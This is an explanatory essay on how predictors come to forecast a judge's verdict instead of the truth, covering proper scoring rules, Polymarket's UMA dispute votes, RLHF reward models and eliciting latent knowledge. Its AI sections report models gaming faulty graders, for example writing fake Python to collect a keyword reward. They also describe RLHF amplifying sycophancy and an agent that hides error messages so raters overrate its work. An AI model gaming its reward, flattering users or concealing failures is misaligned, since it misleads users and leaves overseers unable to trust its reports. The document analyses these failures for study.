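# Predicting the Judge Instead of the Truth in Forecasting, RLHF and Latent Knowledge

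## What does it mean to predict the judge instead of the truth?

A predictor whose score depends on a judge's verdict does best by predicting the verdict. If the judge is always right, this is the same as predicting the truth. But judges make mistakes, and when a predictor can anticipate a mistake, the answer that scores best is not the one it believes. This is an old problem in forecasting, and it now also matters in artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems on the verdicts of people and programs that are sometimes wrong.

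In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on the answer to a question. A contract might pay one dollar if a bill becomes law by June and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a probability of 30%. The resolver is the person, company, vote or program that rules on whether the event took place as the contract defines it. Usually the contract's wording and the facts lead to the same answer, and traders can ignore the resolver. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, pointed out that someone loses out when they diverge. Traders who foresee the divergence stop forecasting what the question-asker cares about, and those who don't foresee it lose money on a question they understood correctly. For example, a contract on a North Korean missile launch resolved to "no" after the launch because the US Department of Defense never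 confirmed it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models to produce outputs that people, called raters, rate highly. Since raters cannot look at every output, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, on the raters' comparisons and use it to rate outputs in their place. In other kinds of training, a program, here called a grader, checks the output, for instance by comparing a final answer with an answer key.

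The last setting concerns latent knowledge, which is what an AI system knows about facts that its human questioners cannot observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting such knowledge in 2021. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a system that reads weather reports listing temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The system may be able to infer whether the sun was shining, but its developers have no measurement of sunshine to check the answer against. Suppose they train a part of the system, called the reporter, to answer their questions. The reporter might be a direct translator, which answers with what the system knows, or a human simulator, which answers as a human with limited evidence would.

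### A truth, a verdict and a score

The three settings share a structure. A question has a true answer Y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A judge gives a verdict J, also 1 or 0. The predictor states a number q between 0 and 1 before learning Y or J. The score depends on q and J, so the truth affects it only by influencing the verdict.

Let p be the predictor's own probability that Y = 1. Predicting the truth then means reporting p, which requires honesty but not being right every time. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who follows linesmen who are 99% accurate. When the linesmen are wrong, the referee's call is false but still honest.

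Meteorologists were among the first to ask what kind of score rewards honesty. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters sometimes resorted to "hedging" or "playing the system". It is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. In response, Brier proposed scoring probabilities by their squared error. The original formula sums over all possible classes of outcome and runs from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, people now commonly count only one square, (q − outcome)², which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a fully confident mistake.

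This Brier score is a proper scoring rule. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines the term by way of a penalty: a rule is proper if a person's expected penalty is lowest when the stated probabilities are the ones the person actually holds, and strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose the rule scores q against the verdict, and the predictor gives the verdict "yes" a probability of m. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the verdict is yes and q² if it is no, so the expected penalty is

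m(1 − q)² + (1 − m)q² = (q − m)² + m(1 − m).

The last term does not depend on q, so the best report is q = m, and any other report worsens the expected score by the square of its distance from m. The rule is still strictly proper, but it elicits a forecast of the verdict, because m is the probability of J, not of Y.

How far m lies from p depends on the judge. Let a be the probability that the judge says yes when the true answer is yes, and b the probability that the judge says yes when the true answer is no. Then

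m = ap + b(1 − p).

If a forecaster gives a claim a probability of 0.30, and the judge has a = 0.95 and b = 0.20, the best report is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.425. Reporting 0.30 instead raises the expected penalty by 0.125², or 0.0156, from about 0.244 to 0.260. This increase is small on one question, but an honest forecaster incurs it every time such a question comes up, so it adds up over a long tournament or training run.

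The same judge also pulls high probabilities down. The best report is 0.95 for a claim that is certainly true and 0.20 for one that is certainly false, and it equals p only at p = 0.80. The problem remains if the predictor must answer yes or no, as Friedl and colleagues' reporter does. With these error rates, the judge is more likely to say yes than no whenever p exceeds 0.40. For a claim with p = 0.45, the honest answer is no, but yes is more likely to earn the reward.

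Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, found the same effect in weather forecasting, where the "judge" is an imperfect observation. Proper scoring rules then favour good forecasts of the observations, so they can rank a worse forecaster of the truth above a better one. For the same reason, the forecaster in the example above who believes 0.30 but says 0.425 would score better than one who says 0.30.

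### Why the kind of error matters

In that example, a and b were the same for every question. The predictor knew how often the judge erred, but given the true answer, no other feature of a case helped it predict whether the judge would err. Such errors are random noise. A learnable error is one that a predictor can foresee from features of the case, such as its length, wording or subject.

With random noise, the formula becomes m = b + (a − b)p, which is a straight line in p. If a exceeds b, the line rises, so claims that are more likely to be true are also more likely to be judged true. Anyone who knows a and b can then recover p from m, since p = (m − b)/(a − b). In the example, (0.425 − 0.20)/0.75 = 0.30. If a equals b, the verdict carries no information about the truth, so p can't be recovered.

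It is also possible to correct the score and leave the report alone. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, showed how to do this when the error rates are known. Write S(q,1) for the ordinary penalty when the outcome is yes and S(q,0) for the penalty when it is no. The corrected penalty is

[(1 − b)S(q,1) − (1 − a)S(q,0)] / (a − b) after a verdict of yes, and

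[aS(q,0) − bS(q,1)] / (a − b) after a verdict of no.

For a report of 0.30 and the judge above, these come to about 0.517 and −0.017. Averaged over the judge's errors, they give 0.49 when the truth is yes and 0.09 when it is no, exactly the penalties from an infallible judge, so the forecaster again does best by reporting 0.30. However, the corrected score is noisier, and the noise grows as a and b get closer together.

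All of this depends on a and b staying the same from case to case. Suppose instead that one claim has p = 0.6 but is judged strictly, with a = 0.7 and b = 0.05, perhaps because it is correct in an unfamiliar way. Its best report is 0.42 + 0.02 = 0.44. Another claim has p = 0.4 but sounds right, so a = 0.95 and b = 0.3, and its best report is 0.38 + 0.18 = 0.56. The less likely claim now ranks higher. A reader who sees only 0.44 and 0.56 cannot tell that this has happened, and correcting the numbers would require the error rates for each case.

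Some errors that vary from case to case do less damage. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows which conclusions still hold when a classifier's training labels contain such errors. If the chance of a mistake differs between cases but does not depend on the true answer, and always stays below one half, then m falls on the same side of 0.5 as p. Yes-or-no decisions therefore stay the same, but the ranking may change. (A claim with p = 0.9 and a 40% chance of error gets 0.58, while one with p = 0.7 and a 5% chance gets 0.68.) The ranking also stays the same if, roughly, mistakes are most common on the closest calls and become rarer as the answer becomes clearer. That pattern plausibly describes a careful human judge, but not a judge whose mistakes depend on style.

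Experiments on training AI models with faulty graders show a similar split. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common method in which a model produces several answers to one problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the grader's errors are random, the expected advantage of a correct answer over an incorrect one is proportional to a − b. If a exceeds b, training eliminates wrong answers, and a noisier grader only slows this down. If b exceeds a, wrong answers take over. In the paper's tests on Python programming problems, the direction of training also changed at a = b.

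The conclusion that random errors only slow learning is probably slightly too optimistic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compares 58 studies of such graders. In one study, a model scored 72% on a mathematics test even though the grader's verdicts were reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% when the verdicts were correct. But a different model collapsed at a 30% error rate, where the theory predicts only slower learning, and random errors also lowered final accuracy in some studies with a fixed training budget. Still, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate.

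The clearest evidence for that comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, in which Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on sums with decimals and deliberately introduced errors into the grader. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also mostly caused delays, because the models learned to avoid that format. The effects were quite different when the grader accepted any answer containing a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly correct working, and its progress stalled below the normal level. When it was "python", the model wrote what looked like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound grader. The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of these effects, because an error that is rare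 at first becomes common once training rewards the behaviour that triggers it.

Human raters are harder to damage on purpose, but the same reasoning applies to them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model will tend to learn any bias that consistently shifts raters' preferences in one direction, because developers train it to predict those preferences. More data of the same kind would not remove the bias.

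### Forecasting the verdict, pleasing the judge and changing the judge's mind

The model that wrote fake Python was doing something different from the forecaster who reported 0.425. People discussing the subject often conflate the two, and often conflate both with a predictor that influences the judge.

A forecaster who predicts the verdict does not change the probability m, so the only harm is to people who read the forecast as a statement about Y.

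A model that writes an answer produces what the judge evaluates. Each possible answer has its own p, a and b, and the best-scoring choice is the one with the highest value of ap + b(1 − p). If the two claims with best reports of 0.44 and 0.56 are candidate answers to the same question, the model scores best by choosing the second, which is less likely to be correct. Having more candidates can make this problem worse, because they are more likely to include a wrong answer that the judge likes. The model doesn't need to forecast the judge for this to happen, since training may just reinforce whatever won approval. A model is called reward-seeking if its behaviour does depend on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

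Changing the judge's mind means altering a and b, or the verdict directly, rather than exploiting errors the judge would make anyway. For example, a resolver might read the market price and treat it as evidence. The usual theory of proper scoring rules excludes this possibility. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that without this assumption, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes, even about the verdict.

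Suppose that publishing a forecast of q makes the probability of a "yes" verdict 0.4 + 0.4q. A forecast of two thirds is accurate, since it leads to a probability of exactly two thirds, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.222. A forecast of 1 leads to a probability of only 0.8, so the forecaster does not believe it, but its expected penalty is only 0.200. Overstating the probability lowers the expected penalty because it makes the verdict easier to predict.

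*Performative Prediction* (2023) calls the two ways to get a good score "learning" and "steering". Forecasters can steer an outcome without persuading anyone. For example, Gil describes forecasters who might use bots to inflate a website's visitor numbers because a question resolves on those numbers. Gil thinks this is uncommon but more likely as the stakes rise.

### The settings side by side

One difference between the settings affects nearly every remedy. A trader already has aims, usually to make money, so the market only has to make honest forecasts profitable. Friedl and colleagues point out that eliciting latent knowledge requires more. Training shapes what the model aims at, and developers also want honest answers after training, in conversations where no reward follows. If the judge makes an error that the model can learn, the model can therefore repeat it in later cases. According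 to a theorem in the same paper, training does not guarantee an honest reporter even if the judge makes no errors.

| | Prediction market | RLHF | Latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who judges** | The resolver | Raters, or a reward model in their place | People or programs that evaluate the reporter's answers |
| **What is hidden** | The outcome, at the time of the forecast | Flaws in the output that the rater does not notice | Facts that the system may know and the judge cannot observe |
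| **Does the truth ever arrive?** | Usually, though sometimes too late or in a form the contract does not recognise | Sometimes, if someone later checks the claim or runs the code | For questions people can check; perhaps never for the others |
| **Where the predictor's aims come from** | The trader already has them | The scoring shapes them | The scoring shapes them |

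## How do forecasters come to bet on the resolver?

Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, leaves its hardest rulings to a vote that anyone can join by buying a particular cryptocurrency. Few questions go to a vote, but when one does, traders need to predict how people will vote, and each voter has reason to predict what the other voters will choose.

### How Polymarket settles a disputed question

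Each question has rules that set out which sources count, when the question closes and how to handle some edge cases. Once the answer seems clear, Polymarket lets anyone propose it by posting a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to challenge the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market pays out on the proposed answer, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. If someone does, a second proposal is made, and the question goes to a vote only if that one is challenged too.

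Before the vote, people spend a day or two posting evidence in the chat channels of UMA, the blockchain protocol that runs the process. The voters are owners of UMA's token who have deposited, or "staked", some of it, and they get votes in proportion to the amount they staked. They have 24 hours to submit their votes in coded form and another 24 hours to reveal them. UMA hides the votes until the second stage so that voters can't copy each other.

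Under UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the version of the voting system launched in 2023, an answer wins only if holders of at least 65% of all staked tokens vote for it. Otherwise the question moves to another round. Stakers who voted for the losing answer or didn't vote forfeit 0.1% of their stake, and the winners share the forfeited tokens in proportion to their stakes.

Let w be the share of all staked tokens behind the winning answer. A voter with a stake of s tokens then loses 0.001s for being on the losing side and gains

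0.001s × (1 − w)/w

for being on the winning side. With 10,000 tokens and w = 0.8, the loss is 10 tokens and the gain is 2.5. Stakers also earn new tokens over time, but at a rate that doesn't depend on how they vote.

### Why voters predict one another

Whether the event happened affects these payments only by influencing how people vote. Suppose the voter with 10,000 tokens is 90% sure that the event did not happen, but thinks "yes" has a 70% chance of winning the vote. The voter expects the winning answer to get 80% of the stake, whichever it is. On average, voting yes costs this voter 1.25 tokens (0.7 × 2.5 − 0.3 × 10) and voting no costs 6.25 (0.3 × 2.5 − 0.7 × 10). Staying out costs 10, so the voter does best by voting yes, even though that answer is probably false.

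The other voters face the same payments, so each voter has to predict people who are also making predictions. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition with the same structure. Readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preference of all the competitors wins a prize. To win, a reader has to predict what the others will choose, rather than pick the faces they find prettiest or even the faces they think others find prettiest, because the others are trying to guess the average too.

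UMA's designers rely on the truth to stop this regress. They borrowed the idea of a focal point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that people who need to coordinate without talking often choose the option that stands out. Two people who have to find each other in New York might both go to a famous landmark at noon. If a team plainly won a match, "yes" stands out, and a voter who expects everyone else to choose it should choose it too.

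Most disputes probably go that way. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined historical Polymarket disputes and found that more than half of the challenges concerned proposals submitted too early. A voter can check whether a proposal was too early by comparing two dates.

Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, argues that the design works much less well when people really disagree, because a dispute usually means the right answer isn't obvious, so in many cases no answer stands out. Hochgürtel underrates how many disputes are routine, at least on Polymarket. The other argument, that an answer can stand out and still be wrong, is harder to rebut. If voters believe most others share a misconception, each does best by voting for it, and the result is stable because nobody gains by switching alone. Hochgürtel calls such answers "phony focal points".

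A March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April appears to be an example. People traded about $7 million on it. According to Liu and colleagues, someone proposed "yes" when there was no qualifying agreement, others challenged the proposal, and the vote upheld it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on decentralised prediction markets, cites this market as a case where voters may have been afraid to vote for the truth because large token holders had visibly backed the wrong answer.

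When the survey appeared, the five largest wallets had 45.6% of the votes, and the top 13 had more than 65%, enough to decide a question without anyone else. A small voter therefore needs to predict only about a dozen wallets, which is easier than the task Keynes's newspaper readers faced. Traders can make the same prediction. One trader, quoted by Cross in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, said disputes were often about "predicting where the largest voting blocs will land".

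Kalshi, Polymarket's main American rival, rules on its own contracts. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the method as having a staff member with good judgment decide. Nobody pays that person to agree with a crowd, so there is no beauty contest, but traders still have to predict how the person will read the contract. The column mentions a contract on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would lose power, which also covered his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Read literally, that might include missing a meeting because he was stuck in an elevator. Traders who expect the staff member to use common sense will usually be right, which makes the resolver easier to predict and the price easier to interpret. The method requires trust in the company, and although Liu and colleagues credit operators like Kalshi with correcting mistakes and preventing manipulation,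 they assume that the operator is trustworthy.

### The Trump–Xi market

In March 2026, Polymarket traders could bet on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Accrue's *Who will Trump talk to in March?* reproduces the rules, which counted any interaction in person, or by voice over phone or video, between March 1 and 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on March 31. The ruling would be based on "a consensus of credible reporting".

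At first the price moved like an ordinary forecast. On March 15, senior American and Chinese officials met in Paris to prepare for a state visit due to begin on March 31, the last day that counted. Soon afterwards Prediction Hunt, a site that tracks prediction markets, put the Polymarket price at 30% and attributed the rise to the talks. The planned visit was a good reason to raise the probability, but the two presidents didn't meet until mid-May, in Beijing.

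Devor reported in Barron's in May 2026 that the price next reached 96.5% after a voter with about a tenth of the votes announced "Yes". There had been no fresh news of a call, so that price is harder to explain as a forecast of a conversation. Polymarket then issued a clarification, and the price fell.

The formula from the previous section, m = ap + b(1 − p), shows roughly what traders must have believed. Here p is the probability that a qualifying conversation took place, and b is the probability of a "yes" ruling if it did not. If traders still put p at 0.30 and were certain that a qualifying conversation would lead to a "yes" ruling (a = 1), a price of 0.965 requires b = 0.95. If they put p at only 0.10, b has to be 0.96. Either way, a trader would have paid that price only if they thought a "yes" ruling was almost certain with or without a conversation.

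Another possible explanation is that traders took the announcement as evidence. The voter might have known about a call that reporters had missed, or noticed a contact earlier in the month that met the definition. In that case p would have risen too. But the later fall in the price counts against this explanation. Polymarket uses clarifications to explain how the rules apply to unforeseen circumstances, and a statement about the rules changes how people expect the vote to go without making a past phone call less likely.

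An answer needs 65% of the stake, so a voter with a tenth of the votes could not decide the outcome alone, but the voter's announcement gave the others something to coordinate on. UMA hides votes during the first stage, but voters can still say in public how they will vote. The price may also have helped. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point*, a study of election markets, that a public price can turn many private opinions into one number that people coordinate around. If this also applies to UMA's voters, they can see from a price of 96.5% which side to join, and traders who bet on a "yes" ruling make one more likely.

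Another market, in May 2026, shows how much weight voters give to Polymarket's clarifications. It asked whether a suicide note by the financier Jeffrey Epstein would become public by May 8. A judge released a purported note on May 6, and a first vote went heavily to "yes". Polymarket then added a clarification pointing out that news organisations had not directly authenticated the note. A second vote came out "no", and several voters gave the clarification as their only reason. This account comes from *Polymarket Isn’t a Prediction Market for the Real World*, whose author had bet against the final ruling and accuses the company of manipulating the result. There was at least a case for the clarification, since the original rules already required credible reports that Epstein had written the note. Still, the evidence was the same in both votes, but by the second every voter knew what Polymarket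 thought and knew that the other voters knew it too.

Traders complained about a similar clarification in a $175 million market on bitcoin sales by the company Strategy. In markets like these, a trader has to forecast what the voters and the platform will decide, as well as the event.

### When voters have bets of their own

UMA's voters may also trade on the questions they rule on. In a sample of 50 votes, Devor found for Barron's that 36 included voters with bets on the question. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain records, published the same month. In that analysis, at least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts, and in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome.

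Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between these two results. If one dispute in five had a conflicted voter, a random sample of 50 should contain about ten such disputes, not 36. Either Barron's sample contained more conflicted disputes than usual, or the two newspapers matched anonymous wallets to bets differently. Both could also have missed bets from accounts that nobody can connect to a voter. Conflicts of interest are probably common, but their exact frequency is uncertain.

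It's also unclear how much a typical conflict matters. A voter with too few tokens to affect the result should still vote with the majority they expect, because their bet pays the same however they vote and they lose part of their stake if they vote for the losing side. Someone who can swing the vote, either with their own tokens or by leading others, has a reason to vote for their own bet. The penalty is only a thousandth of their stake, and a large bet can easily be worth more than that. Conflicts of interest are therefore most dangerous when a few wallets hold most of the votes. According to the Journal's analysis, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes.

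Some voters defend the practice. *Strange Judges* reports that one of them, known as Scout, told the Journal that voters without a bet spend "five minutes max" on research, and that people with money at stake have a reason to find the right answer. This argument has some merit, because reading a disputed contract carefully takes time and the reward for voting correctly is small. But a voter who has already placed a bet has a reason to look for evidence on one side only. UMA.rocks, a group that pools voters' tokens, removed Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout denied wrongdoing.

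Polymarket replies that only about 0.2% of its markets ever reach a vote. Another reply is that the conflicted votes did not change any outcomes. The low rate of votes is a good reason to trust most prices, since even many wrong votes would hardly affect the average market. It is less reassuring to someone trading a question with vague wording, where a dispute is much more likely. By the middle of May 2026, more than 1,150 markets had triggered disputes that year, more than in all of 2025.

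The second reply depends on what counts as changing the result. If the same side keeps its majority without the conflicted votes, those votes did not decide the result by themselves. But a conflicted voter could still have persuaded others to follow, as the voter in the Trump–Xi market seems to have persuaded traders. Testing for that would require knowing how the others would have voted without the announcement.

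### A milder form in forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people compete for accuracy, usually under a proper scoring rule, and the organiser's staff decide how each question came out. The staff normally have no bets and no reason to agree with a crowd, but when a question is vaguely worded, forecasters still think about how the staff will interpret it.

Suppose a question asks whether there will be a "major" cyberattack on a European power grid this year. Two forecasters agree that there is a 10% chance of an unmistakable attack, a 20% chance of a borderline incident and a 70% chance of neither. One thinks there is an 80% chance that the resolver would count a borderline incident as major, so that forecaster's best report is 10% + 20% × 0.8 = 26%. The other puts that chance at 20% and should report 14%. The two disagree only about the resolver, but a reader who sees their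 forecasts would naturally assume that they disagree about cyberattacks.

The arbiter affects the outcome here only in the 20% of cases that are borderline. The question's wording doesn't settle those cases, so forecasters who predict the arbiter's ruling aren't betting on a mistake. In Gil's example, a question about a North Korean missile launch resolved to "no" for lack of official confirmation. That case is more troubling because nobody doubted that the launch had happened. Forecasters can improve their scores on such questions by studying an arbiter's past rulings or asking early for a clarification, but only a clarification makes the forecasts easier for everyone else to interpret.

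### Is there an error if the contract pays on the ruling?

One could object that this misdescribes the contract. A Polymarket share pays one dollar if the resolver rules in its favour, and traders know this when they buy it. On this view, the ruling is the event being forecast, so the price should be judged only by how well it predicts the ruling.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered an argument of the same form in chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Some theorists had claimed that the law is whatever the courts say it is, since nobody can overrule the highest court. Hart imagined a game in which the players keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule. Later they appoint an official scorer, whose rulings are final even when they are mistaken. The scoring rule doesn't change, and the scorer still has a duty to apply it. A player who says that the scorer missed a goal could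 be right, even though the objection won't change the result.

Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer decides. The scorer cannot make a mistake, and players who talk about the score can only be predicting what the scorer will decide. The objection assumes that final rulings must also be infallible, which would make prediction markets a game of this second kind.

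Polymarket's contracts look much more like the first game. They state a condition in the world, such as a conversation taking place before a certain date. Polymarket tells traders to read the rules, and it tells voters that a clarification cannot change the fundamental intent of the question. None of this would make sense if the question had no meaning apart from the ruling. The rules can guide voters only if they also mean something before the vote. In Hart's game of discretion, the rule that the score is whatever the scorer gives doesn't help the scorer decide what score to give. UMA's voters would be in the same position if their only instruction were to vote with the majority, because the majority would have nothing to go on either.

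UMA sometimes describes its system in terms closer to scorer's discretion. Hochgürtel quotes it as stating that the "correct vote is determined by majority consensus", and Liu and colleagues note that a final vote defines the correct outcome as far as the protocol is concerned. Hart accepted that too many wrong rulings can turn a game with a scoring rule into scorer's discretion. Players can tolerate some honest mistakes, but they are no longer playing the original game if the scorer regularly ignores the rule.

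The objection is right that a trader who bets on the ruling and wins has made no mistake, because the contract pays on the ruling. It is also right that sometimes there is no independent answer for the resolver to get wrong. In December 2025, UMA's voters had to decide whether Polymarket's own American exchange had gone "live" when it opened to a small group of testers. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that traders had bet more than $59 million on the question. Hart thought that general words have clear cases and uncertain ones, and that an official has to make a choice in the uncertain ones. A soft launch is plausibly an uncertain case of going live. But if Liu and colleagues describe the Ukraine deal correctly, it was a clear case, and the resolver was wrong, as was anyone who read the final price as the probability of a deal.

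### AI forecasters and automatic resolvers

Developers also train language models to forecast, which takes far more questions with known answers than people have written. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model on about 110,000 questions, around 100,000 of them synthetic. Others have a program write questions from news articles that already contain the answers. In either case, a program or a news report replaces the resolver. Similar programs may eventually resolve markets too. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) suggests using language models for cases that are too complicated for a data feed but do not need a human vote.

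*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such a system errs. The researchers' AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about real events and resolved them several months later by searching the web. About 96% of the questions were clear and verifiable, which the researchers considered better than the rate on Metaculus, a leading forecasting site. The rulings were about 95% accurate, which is good for an automatic system but means that about one in twenty was wrong. By comparison, only about one Polymarket question in 500 reaches a vote.

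What a model learns from wrong rulings depends on which questions the resolver gets wrong. If the resolver reverses 5% of answers at random, the model learns to report 0.05 + 0.9p for an event with probability p, which still ranks events in the right order. A resolver that searches for news is likely to err less randomly, by ruling "no" when it finds no report of an event that happened.

Suppose one question in ten concerns a region with little press coverage, half of the events in those questions happen, and the resolver misses 60% of the ones that do. These misses would make only 3% of all rulings wrong, so the resolver could still be 95% accurate overall. But an event in such a region with a true probability of 50% would have only a 20% chance of a "yes" ruling, so training would teach the model to report 20%. The model would learn that events in these places rarely seem to happen, without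 knowing anything about the resolver.

A test that used the same resolver would not reveal the problem, and developers who used it to compare the two models would choose the worse one. Against the resolver's rulings, a forecast of 20% for such events has an average Brier penalty of 0.16, while an honest forecast of 50% has a penalty of 0.25. Against what actually happened, the penalty for 20% rises to 0.34 and the penalty for 50% stays at 0.25.

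## What do models learn when raters decide the reward?

When a model learns forecasting from an unreliable resolver, people can eventually check its forecasts against what happened. RLHF often has no comparable check, and raters' choices between answers may be the only information about quality that the model receives.

### From comparisons to a reward

In each comparison, a rater reads a prompt x and two answers, y and z, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and developers fit it so that the gap between two numbers predicts the rater's choice:

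P(rater prefers y to z) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It predicts that raters will split evenly between two answers with equal rewards. If the rewards differ by 1, it predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. If raters prefer y in three comparisons out of four, the reward gap that fits their choices is ln 3, or about 1.1.

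To find the rewards, developers minimise the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

−log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)).

The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the rater's choice. This loss is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule like Brier's, so the reward model does best by predicting the rater's choices as accurately as it can. The formula does not include whether either answer was correct, so correct answers get higher rewards only to the extent that raters recognise and prefer them.

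Next, developers train the language model itself to produce answers with high rewards, while keeping it close to the model they started with. They maximise

(average reward) − λ × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

The second term is a penalty for drifting. If π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and the starting model give to an answer, KL is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed, and λ sets how much each unit of drift costs. Without the penalty, the model could end up writing odd text that no rater ever compared and that the reward model happens to overrate. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

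π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(x,y)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user mentions a false belief, and the starting model corrects it 80% of the time and agrees with it 20% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 75% of comparisons, so its reward is higher by ln 3. With λ = 1, training triples the odds of agreement, so the model agrees 43% of the time. It agrees 69% of the time with λ = 0.5 and 95% of the time with λ = 0.25. The reward model still predicts that raters will prefer agreement 75% of the time, but the language model is trained to produce answers they prefer, so it agrees almost every time when λ is small enough.

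In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens in general. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it conflicts with facts or sound judgment. If training is gentle (a large λ), sycophancy increases when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. If training is harder (a small λ), the average of e^(r/λ) matters instead, where r is the reward, and a few answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction earns 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, earns 5. Corrections earn more on average, so with λ = 10 training makes agreement slightly rarer. With λ = 1, the charming answers' high reward makes agreement more common.

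The effect also depends on the starting model. If it agrees with the false belief only 1% of the time, the training that raised agreement from 20% to 43% raises it to just 3%. A model that rarely agrees with the false belief is therefore harder to make sycophantic, at least under moderate pressure. In experiments on several models and datasets, some with deliberately added biases, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and predicted the direction in which the model's behaviour changed.

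### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters don't need a taste for flattery to reward the wrong thing. They may want exactly what the developers want and still go wrong because they can't see everything the model did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put this into the formula. Their rater compares two observations, o and o′, such as the logs that an AI agent leaves behind. From each log the rater forms a belief about what happened, and then prefers the log with the higher expected value:

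P(rater prefers o to o′) = σ(β(E[G | o] − E[G | o′])).

Here G is the real value of what the agent did, the expectations use the rater's beliefs, and β measures how reliably the rater picks the option that seems better. Standard RLHF ignores the difference between a log and what happened. A reward model fit to these choices learns the value the rater expects, G_obs, instead of G.

For any policy, meaning any way for the agent to behave, average G_obs equals average G plus the amount by which the rater overestimates G, minus the amount by which the rater underestimates it. Suppose that the policy RLHF prefers and the policy that is really best are each suboptimal by the other's standard. The RLHF policy then has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G, so the rater must overestimate G more for the RLHF policy than for the best one, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues prove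 this, assuming that the same events always produce the same log. They call the greater overestimation deceptive inflation and the reduced underestimation overjustification. "Deceptive" refers to the rater's false beliefs, and the proof doesn't require the agent to intend them.

In their main example, an agent has to install two software packages, and the second installation may fail. Suppose, for illustration, that it fails half the time, that a success is worth 6, and that a failure with a visible error message is worth −4. Attempting the second installation with errors visible is then worth 1 on average. The agent can also hide error messages. A hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing, so attempting the installation with errors hidden is worth 0 on average.

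The rater sees only the log. If it contains nothing about the second package, the rater thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried, which would be worth 0. The rater therefore values such a log at −1.5 and the policy of hiding errors at 2.25 on average, more than twice as much as an open attempt. An open attempt seems better only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds.

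Overjustification is less sinister. In another example, a successful installation prints no message by default, and an overly suspicious rater assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent learns to print a long log, which convinces the rater even though the rater would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

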